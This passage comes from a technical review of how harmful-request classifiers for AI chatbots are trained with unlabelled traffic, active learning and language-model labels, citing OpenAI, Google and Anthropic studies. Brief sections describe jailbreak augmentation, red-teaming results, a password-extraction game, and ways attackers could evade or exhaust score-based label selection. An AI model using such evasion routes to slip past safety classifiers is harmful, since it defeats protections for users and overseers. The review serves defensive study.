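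The estimate also uses the best of six variants on the test set, so it overstates what a developer could expect from choosing a variant in advance. FixMatch with language-model rewriting scored 0.783 with 200 labels, which corresponds to about 550 labels rather than 770.

### How much did the rewriting contribute?

With back-translation and 200 labels, FixMatch did no better than a classifier trained on the labels alone. At that size, it improved only when language models rewrote the prompts, and these models had already learned a good deal about which words signal harm. But MultiMatch gained 0.032 with back-translation, so unlabelled prompts can help without that knowledge. A stricter test would also train the labels-only classifier on language-model rewrites of its 200 prompts, since these might improve it without any unlabelled prompts.

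Results were less favourable on the other test sets. On AEGIS 2.0 with 200 labels, every method that used back-translation did worse than training on the labels alone, by at least 0.07. On OpenAI's test set with 2,000 labels, all six semi-supervised classifiers also did worse. The three that used language-model rewriting scored lowest there, although they scored highest on WildGuard.

Dinută and colleagues suggest that their small model may generalise poorly and that the unlabelled prompts needed to come from more than one source. Those prompts were the rest of WildGuard's largely synthetic training set, so they were very different from deployment traffic. Training on them may have fitted the classifier more closely to WildGuard's style and policy and so worsened its performance on OpenAI's set.

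Classifiers that identify which AI system made an image provide similar evidence. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) compares pseudo-labelling with another way of using unlabelled images. Pseudo-labelling did slightly better on generators that the labelled data covered, but the other method did better on the harder generators it did not cover. The paper concludes that pseudo-labelling mainly reinforces patterns already in the labelled data.

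The choice of labels can matter much more than the unlabelled pool. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), a classifier based on an eight-billion-parameter model and trained on WildGuard has an F1 score of 0.889 on WildGuard's test set, only slightly better than the much smaller model's 0.870. On ToxicChat's real user requests, it scores 0.693, while the same design trained on ToxicChat's own labels scores 0.837. This 0.14 difference is five times what the unlabelled prompts added on WildGuard with 2,000 labels.

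### Pseudo-labels on unfamiliar or rare content

Pseudo-labelling can make a classifier worse when the unlabelled text comes from a new source. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, trained hate-speech classifiers on one of three public datasets of social media posts. Each classifier then pseudo-labelled the posts in another dataset that it could classify confidently and trained on them, for up to six rounds. Across the six combinations of datasets, average AUROC fell from 0.672 to 0.647. It fell in three and rose in one. In the remaining two, the classifier was never confident enough to produce any pseudo-labels.

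Labelling just 200 random posts from the new dataset raised the average to 0.765 and helped far more than using the classifier's own predictions on a pool of several thousand posts. The classifiers' initial labels were a poor fit for the new posts, whereas Dinută and colleagues drew their labelled and unlabelled prompts from the same benchmark.

Self-labelling works better when the process that produces the labels is more accurate than the one trained on them. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) repeatedly trained a language model to immediately give the verdicts it had reached through long reasoning. After five rounds, the model performed almost as well as one trained on correct labels.

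Another obstacle is that harmful requests are rare, so even a low rate of confident mistakes on benign requests can produce enough false "harmful" pseudo-labels to outnumber the correct ones. Suppose a classifier confidently marks 80% of harmful requests as harmful, but also 5% of benign ones. The table shows how many of a million requests it would pseudo-label as harmful.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Correct harmful pseudo-labels | Wrong harmful pseudo-labels | Share that are wrong |
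|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400,000 | 25,000 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 49,950 | 98% |

A method that works on a benchmark with many harmful prompts could therefore fail on traffic, even if the classifier's accuracy on each kind of request stays the same. Raising the confidence threshold for harmful verdicts would reduce the number of false ones, but it might also exclude most of the 800 correct ones.

### Finding malicious prompts by how unusual they are

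Fang and colleagues designed VLMGuard, their method that trains without labelled harmful requests, for pools in which malicious prompts are rare. Let fᵢ be the list of numbers that represents prompt i at one layer of a model that reads images and text. Let μ be the average of these lists, and v₁, …, vₖ the k directions along which they vary most, which VLMGuard finds by singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation. The score of a prompt is

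κᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ λⱼ ⟨fᵢ − μ, vⱼ⟩².

The angle brackets give the prompt's distance from the average along direction j. The weight λⱼ, called a singular value, is larger for directions with more variation. Prompts that score above a threshold T get the pseudo-label "malicious", and the rest get "benign". A small neural network then learns to predict these labels from fᵢ.

The idea is that benign prompts determine the average because there are so many of them, while malicious prompts lie far from it. Whether this also makes them stand out along the main directions depends on how rare they are. Let Δ be the distance between the average malicious prompt and the average benign one, and let π here be the malicious share of the pool. Fang and colleagues prove that the top direction is reasonably well aligned with the difference between the two averages if

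π(1 − π)Δ² ≥ 2σ²,

where σ² is the largest variance within the two groups along any direction. When π is 0.5%, the averages must be about 20 standard deviations apart to meet this condition. When π is 0.1%, they must be about 45 apart.

The method can still work if the condition fails, because it uses several directions. In the benchmark data, the top ten directions captured at least 80% of the squared distance between the averages when π was 0.5%. In real traffic, though, the top directions could easily reflect differences in language, topic and length instead.

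In tests on three mixtures of public benchmarks with π = 0.5%, VLMGuard averaged an AUROC of 93.0% with the open model LLaVA and 94.8% with Qwen2.5-VL. Asking GPT-5.4 to judge the prompts directly gave 89.4%. With LLaVA, a detector trained on fully labelled data averaged 92.8%, about the same as VLMGuard, which used hardly any labels.

These results came from small simulated pools containing 80, 6 and 4 malicious prompts. The pseudo-labels were also poor. In the pool with six malicious prompts, only five of the 20 prompts that scored above the threshold were malicious. The final classifier still did better than the score itself. When Fang and colleagues paraphrased benign prompts, the score went up, while the classifier's scores changed much less.

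Fang and colleagues used 100 labelled samples to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold, and these samples may have contributed a lot to the results. More than half of the prompts in the full benchmarks are malicious. If the labelled samples had the same balance, they included over 50 malicious prompts, many more than two of the three unlabelled pools contained. Training the same classifier on those 100 labelled samples alone would show how much the unlabelled prompts added.

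VLMGuard still achieved an AUROC of 91.1% when benign and malicious prompts came from the same collection, which suggests that it was not just learning to tell collections apart. It may work less well for text-only chatbots. Replacing Qwen2.5-VL with a text-only model lowered AUROC on one benchmark from 92.0% to 79.7%, perhaps because some prompts are malicious only in combination with their image.

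AUROC also fell, from 97.8% to 92.0%, when the number of benign prompts rose from 100 to 1,275 and the number of malicious prompts stayed fixed. The method therefore gets less accurate as malicious prompts become a smaller share of the traffic. Collecting more traffic wouldn't necessarily make it worse, because that would normally add malicious prompts too.

### What AUROC leaves out

A developer can't tell from an AUROC of 94% how many false alarms to expect. Suppose that 5,000 of a million requests (0.5%) are malicious, and that two classifiers both have an AUROC of 95%. Classifier A scores 90% of the malicious requests above every benign one and scores the rest at random, so it can catch 4,500 malicious requests without a false alarm. Classifier B scores every malicious request just below the top 5% of benign ones, so it has to flag 49,750 benign requests before it catches a malicious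 one.

Fang and colleagues also report detection rates for one benchmark, on which VLMGuard's AUROC was 94.4%. The table applies those rates to the same million requests.

| False positive rate | Malicious requests caught, of 5,000 | Benign requests flagged | Share of flags that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,664 | 995 | 63% |
| 1% | 3,725 | 9,950 | 27% |
| 10.84% | 4,750 | 107,858 | 4% |

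A developer who wants to catch 95% of malicious requests would therefore have to accept more than 100,000 false alarms per million requests. The row for a false positive rate of 0.1% may also understate the number of false alarms. The test set had only 558 benign prompts, so a classifier could meet that rate only by raising no false alarms at all. Its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.53%, which would mean about 5,300 false alarms per million requests instead of 995.

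AUROC can also barely change while a deployed classifier starts flagging many more benign prompts. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied linear classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons.

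Using stored benign prompts to set a new threshold restored the false positive rate without new labels. Deployment traffic could replace those prompts when harmful requests are rare, although a change in the share of harmful requests would bias the new threshold.

### OpenAI's experiment with deployment traffic

Markov and colleagues at OpenAI built a moderation system, which OpenAI made available to outside developers. It is a small GPT model with eight outputs. Five cover the top-level categories of OpenAI's 2022 policy, and the other three cover sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence.

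Their method of making public texts and traffic hard to distinguish is called domain-adversarial training. A shared part of the network turns each text into a list of numbers, from which the eight outputs predict the categories. An additional part, called the critic, gives each text a score based on the same numbers. Training adjusts the critic to push the average scores of the two sources apart, and the shared part to bring them together. In symbols, training solves

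min { L_c + λ · max L_d },

where L_c is the classification loss on labelled texts and L_d is the difference between the critic's two averages. The maximum is over the critic's weights, which have a size limit so that the difference can't grow without end. The minimum is over the weights in the rest of the network, and λ is 0.01. Computing L_d requires knowing only where each text came from, so the traffic needs no labels.

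The experiment used 100,000 unlabelled requests and three sets of labelled data. The smallest had about 90,000 public texts, the next added 69,000 synthetic ones, and the largest also added 60,000 labelled requests from traffic. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) on labelled traffic. AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall and, unlike AUROC, depends on how common harmful texts are in the test set.

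| Labelled training data | Self-harm, labels only | Self-harm, with unlabelled traffic | Average of eight categories, labels only | Average of eight categories, with unlabelled traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.385 | 0.532 |
| Public and synthetic | 0.086 | 0.296 | 0.458 | 0.533 |
| Public, synthetic and traffic | 0.621 | 0.632 | 0.713 | 0.728 |

The unlabelled traffic helped a great deal when all the labels came from other sources, but the average gain was only 0.015 once the training set included labelled traffic. The scores for sexual content, hate and violence fell slightly, while the score for graphic violence, the lowest of the eight, rose from 0.443 to 0.533.

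Labelled traffic helped much more than unlabelled traffic. Starting from the public and synthetic data, adding 60,000 labelled requests raised the average by 0.255, while adding 100,000 unlabelled ones raised it by 0.075. The labels would cost about $18,000 at the rate used earlier. However, OpenAI's usual procedure for choosing what to label favoured suspicious requests, so labelling 60,000 randomly chosen requests might have helped less.

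Markov and colleagues suspect that some scores fell because the network did not learn a representation that suited both public texts and traffic. Different rates of harmful content in the two sources could also have contributed. If 20% of public texts are hateful but only 0.2% of traffic is, a feature that detects hate perfectly will have very different averages in the two sources. Domain-adversarial training penalises that difference, so it can weaken a feature the classifier needs.

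### The missing experiment

All three studies found that unlabelled prompts helped when suitable labels were scarce, and the two that varied the number of labels found smaller gains with more labels. Studies of related tasks had similar results. *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (2026) tested methods that combine unlabelled posts about disasters with a language model's pseudo-labels. The methods' advantage was greatest with 5 to 10 labelled examples per class and declined as labels were added. In the hate-speech experiments by Shubeli and colleagues, a language model's pseudo-labels raised average AUROC by 0.100 with 200 human labels and by 0.008 with 2,000.

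None of the three studies measured how a classifier improves as the amount of real traffic grows. OpenAI's 100,000 unlabelled requests equal about three seconds of ChatGPT traffic at its June 2025 volume. There is also no large transductive test. Yan and colleagues included the unlabelled alarms their method had to rank in its training, but there were only 510 across all four test settings.

Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on this scale for automatic emergency braking in cars. In *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, they increased the unlabelled driving data from one million to one billion short recordings and found consistent gains in safety. A small labelled set helped correct the model that produced the pseudo-labels. The researchers could also use the physics of motion to filter out implausible pseudo-labels, but there is no equivalent check on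 whether a request is harmful.

No company or research group appears to have published a comparable study of harmful requests. Such a study would start from a current pretrained model and test several label counts, each with increasing amounts of deployment traffic. It would give the labels-only classifier the same help from language models, and would measure recall on later traffic at a fixed, low false positive rate.

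## Does choosing which requests to label save more?

Choosing which requests to label can save far more labels than training on unlabelled requests. In the best cases, the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of 1/ε instead of with 1/ε. In the rare-harm construction, that number falls by a factor of about 2,000. The saving shrinks or disappears when harmful requests could be anywhere in the traffic, because reviewers have to search for them.

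In the usual version of active learning, the learner has a large pool of unlabelled requests. It picks one, gets its label from a reviewer, and uses that label to choose the next request.

### Binary search on a score

With random labels, a developer who has a score for each request and lacks only the cut-off needed 300 labels for an error of 1% with 95% confidence. The developer could instead collect 300 unlabelled requests, sort them by score, and have a reviewer start with the middle one. If it is harmful, so is everything above it, and if it is benign, so is everything below it. Each label halves the number of requests still in doubt, so nine labels are enough to classify all 300. This gives the developer the same information and the same guarantee as labelling every request.

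*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) gives an example in which reaching an error of 0.01% takes about 30,000 labels if requests are chosen at random and 15 if they are chosen by binary search. The number of labels needed to reach an error of ε is of order 1/ε with random labelling and log(1/ε) with binary search. Binary search still needs a pool containing as many requests as the random method would have labelled.

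Most classes of classifiers have no single score to sort by. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published a more general method in 1994, which goes through the traffic one request at a time. If every classifier that fits the existing labels would give a request the same label, the learner records that label. Otherwise, it sends the request to a reviewer. In the cut-off example, the reviewer sees only requests that score between the highest known benign one and the lowest known harmful one. For 300 requests, that takes at most about 12 labels on average.

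### The disagreement coefficient

The number of labels this method needs depends on how quickly the disagreements disappear. Let h be the correct classifier and B(h, r) the set of classifiers that differ from h on at most a share r of requests. Let DIS(B(h, r)) be the region where at least two of those classifiers disagree. The disagreement coefficient is

θ(ε) = the largest value of P(DIS(B(h, r)))/r for any r ≥ ε,

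taking whichever h in the class makes it largest.

For cut-offs, θ is at most 2. If a cut-off differs from the true one on at most 1% of requests, then at most 1% of the traffic lies between them. Such cut-offs can fall on either side of the true one, so the region of disagreement covers at most 2% of the traffic.

Once the learner has narrowed the candidates to those with an error of at most r, it needs labels only for requests on which those candidates disagree. These make up at most a share θr of the traffic. To halve the remaining error, the learner's error rate on these requests must be at most about 1/(2θ), which takes on the order of θd labels, where d is the VC dimension. Getting from a large error down to ε takes about log₂(1/ε) halvings. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) gives a bound of this form for a variant of the method, which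 needs about θ(ε)·d·log²(1/ε) labels, up to smaller logarithmic factors, and on the order of d/ε unlabelled requests.

### When choosing saves nothing

Now suppose harmful requests fall within a band of scores instead of above a cut-off. For example, if the score measures technical detail, vague requests might be harmless, very advanced ones might come from specialists, and only some range in between might be dangerous. Each classifier marks one such band as harmful.

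Choosing which requests to label hardly helps if the band could be very narrow. If there are 1,000 equally common scores, at most one of which is harmful, finding that 500 are benign doesn't show which of the other 500 might be harmful. Finding the harmful one can therefore take nearly 1,000 labels, however the learner chooses requests. Every band that contains at most 0.1% of the traffic differs from "all benign" on at most 0.1% of requests, and together these bands cover all the traffic, so the disagreement coefficient θ(0.1%) is 100% / 0.1% = 1,000.

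Lines on a plane have the same problem. If the requests lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest, so the harmful request could again be any of them. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, describe such cases with the star number, s. This is the size of the largest set of requests for which the class contains one classifier and, for each request in the set, another classifier that disagrees with the first on that request alone. The star number is 2 for cut-offs but infinite for bands and for linear classifiers on two or more features.

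In the realizable case, they prove that the worst-case number of chosen labels is at least on the order of the largest of

min(s, 1/ε), d and log(1/ε).

When the star number is infinite, the number of labels needed therefore grows as 1/ε, as it does with random labelling. The bound also always includes the VC dimension d, so no choice of requests can reduce the number of labels below the order of d. These are again worst-case results. For a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the centre of evenly spread data, the coefficient θ stays bounded as ε shrinks, so choosing which requests to label saves a great deal of labelling. But such a boundary marks half of all requests as harmful, which is very different from deployment traffic.

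Wang and Dughmi study learners that can also write new requests and have them labelled. For lines on a plane, this restores the logarithmic rate. A line that separates one point from the rest of the circle continues outside the circle, so the label of a point far outside can rule out about half the possible lines. For bands, writing requests doesn't help. It is also unclear what request a point far outside all real traffic would represent. A reviewer can't apply a policy to text that makes no sense, and Wang and Dughmi note that synthesized queries can be unnatural or hard to interpret.

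### Starting from a known harmful request

In the band problem, a learner that has one harmful request can find each end of the band by binary search. In a pool of 100,000 requests, the two searches take at most 34 labels. But at a prevalence of 0.1%, the learner must label about 3,000 random requests to have a 95% chance of finding that first harmful one.

Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore let the learner ask a person to search for an example. They give the case of hate-speech filters, where a quick web search finds plenty of hateful text but a random batch may contain none. In their model, the learner shows the person the classifiers it has not ruled out, and the person returns a request that all of them get wrong, if one exists. For a single band and evenly spread requests, one known harmful request reduces the disagreement coefficient from order 1/ε to at most 4.

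If harmful requests occupy k separate bands, the coefficient is at most 4k once the learner has a harmful example from each band and benign ones between them. The learner makes at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches, and the number of labels grows with powers of k and log(1/ε). Red-team prompts could provide these starting examples for harmful-request classifiers. But a phishing prompt doesn't help find the band that contains harassment, so each separate kind of harm needs its own example.

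*Gandalf the Red* (2025) used a practical version of this for attacks from a game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. The researchers trained a simple classifier for each type of attack, starting with a small random sample and then using active learning. When a type was too rare to turn up at random, they searched for prompts similar to a chosen text. After enough labels, active learning often selected edge cases, such as prompts that mixed English and Arabic for the non-English category.

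### When reviewers disagree

Binary search relies on correct labels, since one wrong verdict can send it to the wrong half. A learner can ask several reviewers about the same request, but this takes many verdicts when their opinions are almost evenly split. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) illustrates a result by Kääriäinen with traffic consisting of a single request, on which reviewers' verdicts lean one way by ε. Finding out which way takes on the order of 1/ε² verdicts, and choosing which requests to label can't help because there is only one.

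Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (2025) that choosing which requests to label always helps to some extent in the agnostic setting, which had long been an open question. When requests are picked at random, the main term in the number of labels needed is of order dν/ε², where ν is the error of the best classifier in the class. When the learner chooses them, Hanneke's bound reduces this term to order dν²/ε². In earlier general bounds, the term also included the disagreement coefficient or something similar, which could cancel the saving.

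For a linear classifier on 1,024 features, with ν = 0.1% and ε = 0.01%, the main term falls from about 103 million labels to about 103,000, ignoring constants. But other terms remain. For linear classifiers, Hanneke and Yang prove that any learner also needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels, which is 10,000 here. Their upper bound for a more favourable kind of noise contains a term of d/ε, or about 10 million. When harm is rare, much of the labelling may therefore go into searching for rare requests, which Hanneke's improvement to the main term doesn't remove.

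Choosing between two possible policies is easier. If they differ on 0.1% of requests, a learner needs about 2,300 random labels to distinguish them reliably. But a developer who knows both policies can search the traffic for a request on which they disagree, and if one policy is exactly right, labelling that request is enough. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* points out that if neither policy is exactly right but each request has a fixed correct verdict, K labels are enough, where K is the number of different requests on which the policies disagree. K doesn't depend on ε.

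Allowing the classifier to abstain also helps. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy count each abstention as slightly less than half an error, for example 0.49. For cut-offs, the number of chosen labels then grows only as log²(1/ε), even if reviewers disagree and no classifier in the class is perfect. But the bound also contains a factor of 1/p², where p is the discount below one half, and this factor is 10,000 when p = 0.01. When harm is rare, even a few abstentions also add a relatively large amount of error. At π = 0.1%, abstaining on 0.2% of requests adds about as much error as flagging nothing.

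### Rare harm with chosen labels

In the rare-harm construction, one common benign request makes up 99.9% of traffic. The remaining share, π = 0.1%, consists of 1,024 rare requests, and a coin toss decides whether each is harmful or benign. Reducing the expected error to a tenth of π took about 1.65 million labels on randomly chosen requests.

Suppose the developer collects the same 1.65 million requests without labels. They include about 80% of the rare requests, or 819. If reviewers label one copy of each, the learner has the same information as it would from all 1.65 million labels, so its expected error is the same. At 30 cents a label, the cost falls from $494,000 to about $250.

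With a pool of seven million requests, only about one of the 1,024 rare requests is likely to be missing. Labelling each rare request once then takes at most 1,024 labels, or about $307, and almost eliminates the error. The saving also grows as harm gets rarer. At π = 0.017%, random labelling takes 9.69 million labels to reduce the error to a tenth of π, but 819 chosen labels still suffice if the pool is large enough. The number of chosen labels can't fall much further, because the classifier still has a 50% chance of misclassifying each unlabelled rare request.

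Unlimited amounts of the same traffic couldn't reduce the number of labels needed when requests are chosen at random. The pool is valuable here because it contains the rare requests, which the developer can show to a reviewer.

This example makes the choice unusually easy, because the learner only has to skip copies of requests that already have labels. In real traffic, most benign requests differ from one another too. If all 999,000 benign requests in a million were different, skipping copies would leave nearly all of them for reviewers to read. The developer therefore needs a way to guess which requests are worth labelling, and usually uses an existing classifier's score.

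### OpenAI's comparison of chosen and random labels

In 2022, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI compared a classifier trained on requests chosen for labelling with one trained on randomly selected requests. Both started with 6,000 labelled public texts. In each of three rounds, the current classifier scored 500,000 requests from traffic, annotators labelled about 2,000 of them, and the team retrained the classifier on the enlarged set.

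The team's method for choosing requests combined three pipelines:

- The first took requests at random, so that part of the training data still resembled the traffic.
- The second took random requests that scored above a threshold in some category, which were likely to be undesired.
- The third took requests with a score closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

The team then pooled the results and adjusted them for diversity, using information attached to each request. It weighted each group in proportion to the square root of its size, so a group with 100 times as many requests as another would get only ten times the weight.

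| Category | Share of random samples | Share of chosen samples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
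| Any category | 3.43% | 40.46% | 11.8 |

Over three rounds, 6,000 chosen labels would include about 2,430 undesired examples, while the same number of random labels would include about 206. Finding 2,430 at random would take about 71,000 labels and cost about $21,000 instead of $1,800. The ratio for the rarest category is less certain, because that category makes up only 0.03% of random samples, or about two examples in 6,000.

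The chosen labels also produced better classifiers. After three rounds, average precision was higher in every category than with random labels. Markov and colleagues report improvements of up to tenfold for rare categories, though a tenfold improvement from near zero can still leave a low score. Both methods used the same number of labels and the same source of traffic, so the comparison is good evidence that choosing helped. It is stronger evidence for using deployment traffic this way than OpenAI's experiment with unlabelled training data is for using it there, since that benefit nearly vanished once the training set contained labelled traffic.

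The size of the pool also mattered. At a rate of 0.03%, a pool of 2,000 requests would contain less than one hateful threat on average, while a pool of 500,000 would contain about 150. The first classifier had learned only from public texts, which differ greatly from OpenAI's traffic, so a classifier doesn't need to be accurate to help choose which requests to label.

The experiment doesn't show which pipeline helped most. Markov and colleagues call their strategy quite simple, and they did not try to select for variety in the text because that required too much computation. A score of 0.5 may also be a poor guide when harm is rare, since the score that best separates the two classes can be different. Nuggehalli, Zhang and colleagues address this in *Improved Algorithm for Deep Active Learning under Imbalance via Optimal Separation* by first looking for the point of separation and then selecting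 uncertain examples near it. This turns the problem back into a search along a line, allowing for wrong labels and labelling in batches.

### Google's experiment with advertisements

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, report a much larger reduction in labels at Google Ads. Their classifiers look for advertisements that break a policy, such as clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of production traffic. The procedure is as follows:

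1. Give a language model a description of the policy and have it label a large number of ads.
2. Group the ads it labelled "clickbait" into clusters, and do the same separately for those it labelled "benign".
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, find pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels.
4. Send these pairs to experts. If there are too many, give priority to pairs that cover more of the range of ads.
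5. Use some of the experts' labels to fine-tune the model and the rest to test it, then repeat with the new model.

The process stops when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or when it no longer improves. Krause and Chang measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares two sets of labels. Like the Fleiss' kappa used for WildGuard, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

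They fine-tuned two models, with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters, on an easier and a harder task. They trained one version of each model on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, and the other on 250 to 450 expert labels for selected ads.

| Model and task | Kappa with about 100,000 crowd labels | Kappa with 250 to 450 chosen expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
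| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved considerably with less than 1% of the labels. The smaller one scored about the same with a few hundred labels as with 100,000, but its scores were so low that the model itself may have been the limit, whichever set of labels it was trained on.

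The choice of ads may not explain the whole saving, because the labels also became more accurate. Pairs of experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one, while the crowd workers' labels agreed with the experts' at only 0.59 and 0.41. The share of positive examples also rose, from about 5% in the crowd data to about 40% in the chosen data. Separating these effects would require training some models on expert labels for a few hundred random ads and others on crowd labels for the chosen ads.

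Krause and Chang consider label quality essential. In their experience, chosen labels reliably outperform crowd labels only if the annotators agree at a kappa above 0.8. This is plausible for a method that selects the most confusing pairs, because less careful annotators are most likely to mislabel those ads.

The scores may also overstate the benefit for ordinary traffic. The ads that experts labelled for testing were selected the same way as those they labelled for training, so both sets consisted of confusing ads. A model trained on such ads has an advantage on that test, and it could do worse than the crowd-trained model on the easy ads that make up most of the traffic. Even the best models' scores, 0.56 and 0.38, were slightly below the crowd workers' agreement with the experts.

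Still, the procedure could save money even if experts are expensive. The easier task used about 400 training examples and 250 test examples, which would require 1,300 verdicts if two experts judged each one. Buying 100,000 crowd labels at 30 cents each would cost $30,000, so the expert labels would be cheaper if each verdict cost less than about $23. Krause and Chang report reductions of up to 10,000-fold for larger models in production, but don't give the models' scores.

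### Harm that the classifier doesn't recognise

Selecting requests by score finds harmful requests that the classifier already partly detects. If a new kind of harmful request scores as low as ordinary traffic, it is neither above the threshold nor close to 0.5, so reviewers never see it. Similarly, Google's procedure sends none of the ads in a harmful cluster to an expert if the first model labels the whole cluster "benign" and no clickbait cluster overlaps it. Retraining doesn't correct this, because the new labels are for examples the classifier was already uncertain about.

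In the earlier example with 600 phishing and 400 harassment requests per million, suppose the classifier detects phishing but gives harassment requests scores near zero. A pool of 500,000 requests contains about 200 harassment requests, but the two score-based pipelines select none of them. Only the random pipeline can select any. If it receives 2,000 of the 6,000 labels, it has a 55% chance of including at least one harassment request. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 7,500 random labels.

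A learner that requests labels for every request on which the remaining classifiers disagree doesn't have this blind spot, at least in the realizable case. It avoids it by checking everywhere harm could be, so it saves no labels on narrow bands. Score-based selection needs fewer labels because it relies on the current classifier being roughly right about where to look. If a kind of harm makes up 0.01% of traffic and looks benign to the classifier, random sampling takes about 30,000 labels, or $9,000, to find one example with 95% confidence.

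People can often find the first example with less effort. An editor might notice a harmful request that got past the filter, or a tester might think of a new type of attack. Before each new model was released, Markov and colleagues had testers probe it for weaknesses that the test set missed. The testers found, for instance, that the classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. Once reviewers have one example of an unfamiliar kind of harm, they can search the stored traffic for similar requests and label those.

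Attackers can also exploit selection by score. Harmful requests that the classifier confidently calls benign are the most useful to them and the least likely to reach a reviewer. They could also send thousands of borderline requests to use up the labelling budget. A limit per account makes this harder, as it does for other planted requests. *Gandalf the Red* allowed at most two prompts per player in most levels of the game, though the purpose was to make the data more diverse.

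## Does labelling by language models remove the problem?

Using language models to label data removes most of the cost of labelling, but people still have to write the policy and check the model's labels. Anthropic already trains its best-documented classifiers mainly on examples that language models write from a set of rules, and it tests those classifiers on deployment traffic.

### Training from written rules

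Sharma and colleagues call their set of rules a constitution. It lists kinds of content that the classifier should block, such as advice on acquiring restricted chemicals, and kinds it should allow, such as explanations of school chemistry. Their pipeline from January 2025 works as follows:

1. A language model without the usual refusals writes requests in each category, then writes harmful and harmless replies to them.
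2. Another language model filters out any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software translates or paraphrases the examples, or adds known jailbreak techniques. The labels stay the same, because these changes are meant to preserve the meaning.
4. The developers fine-tune one classifier for requests and another for replies, using these examples and a pool of harmless text.

The harmless pool came from outside contractors, not Claude's users. Sharma and colleagues used traffic to test the finished system, which covered chemical weapons. The system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. That is 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The system blocked 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, while the model without classifiers blocked 14%.

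An earlier prototype, with rules that covered more kinds of weapons, had refused about 44% of traffic. With the same rules, the improved method reduced the false positive rate on traffic to about 1.74%. The improvements included a longer list of harmless topics, new thresholds and more varied rewriting.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes the successor system, which classifies each request together with its reply. Its first stage is a linear probe, a linear classifier that uses the internal activations of the model it protects. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes those activations anyway. It scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

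Anthropic ran this system silently on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges, so at most about 0.05% of benign exchanges were flagged. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on synthetic examples, replacing the yes-or-no labels with soft labels, which are scores between 0 and 1, from a classifier they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. The original labels worked about as well as the soft ones. About a quarter of the dataset was enough, and adding more did not improve the probe, so more labels of the same kind would not have helped it. Sharma and colleagues, however, found that larger training sets substantially improved their fine-tuned classifiers.

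### Harmless examples near the policy line

An experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests a limit to using ordinary traffic as benign training data. They trained classifiers with and without synthetic examples from the harmless half of the constitution, keeping the pool of harmless text in both cases. Adding the synthetic examples improved robustness against jailbreaks by more than 40%.

Harmless examples help a classifier catch attacks. A classifier that can't recognise harmless chemistry requests gives them high scores, so the developer has to raise the threshold to avoid refusing them, and more attacks fall below it. Training on harmless examples close to the policy line lowers their scores, so the developer can lower the threshold.

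Deployment traffic also contains requests near the line between harmful and benign, but these are the ones a developer can least safely assume to be benign. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests concern dangerous chemistry and 100 of those are harmful. The harmful requests make up 0.01% of all traffic but 10% of the dangerous chemistry requests. Treating all 1,000 as benign would train the classifier to allow requests it is supposed to catch.

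A low average refusal rate can also hide mistakes that mostly affect one group of users. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of chemistry conversations from a public collection, about nine times the increase on general traffic. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in one chemistry test and 26% in GPQA, a much harder one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data more representative of production traffic could produce better classifiers, but they report no experiment on this.

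### Language models as annotators

A language model can also label requests that people have already sent. The model that supplies the labels is usually called the teacher, and the classifier that learns from them is the student.

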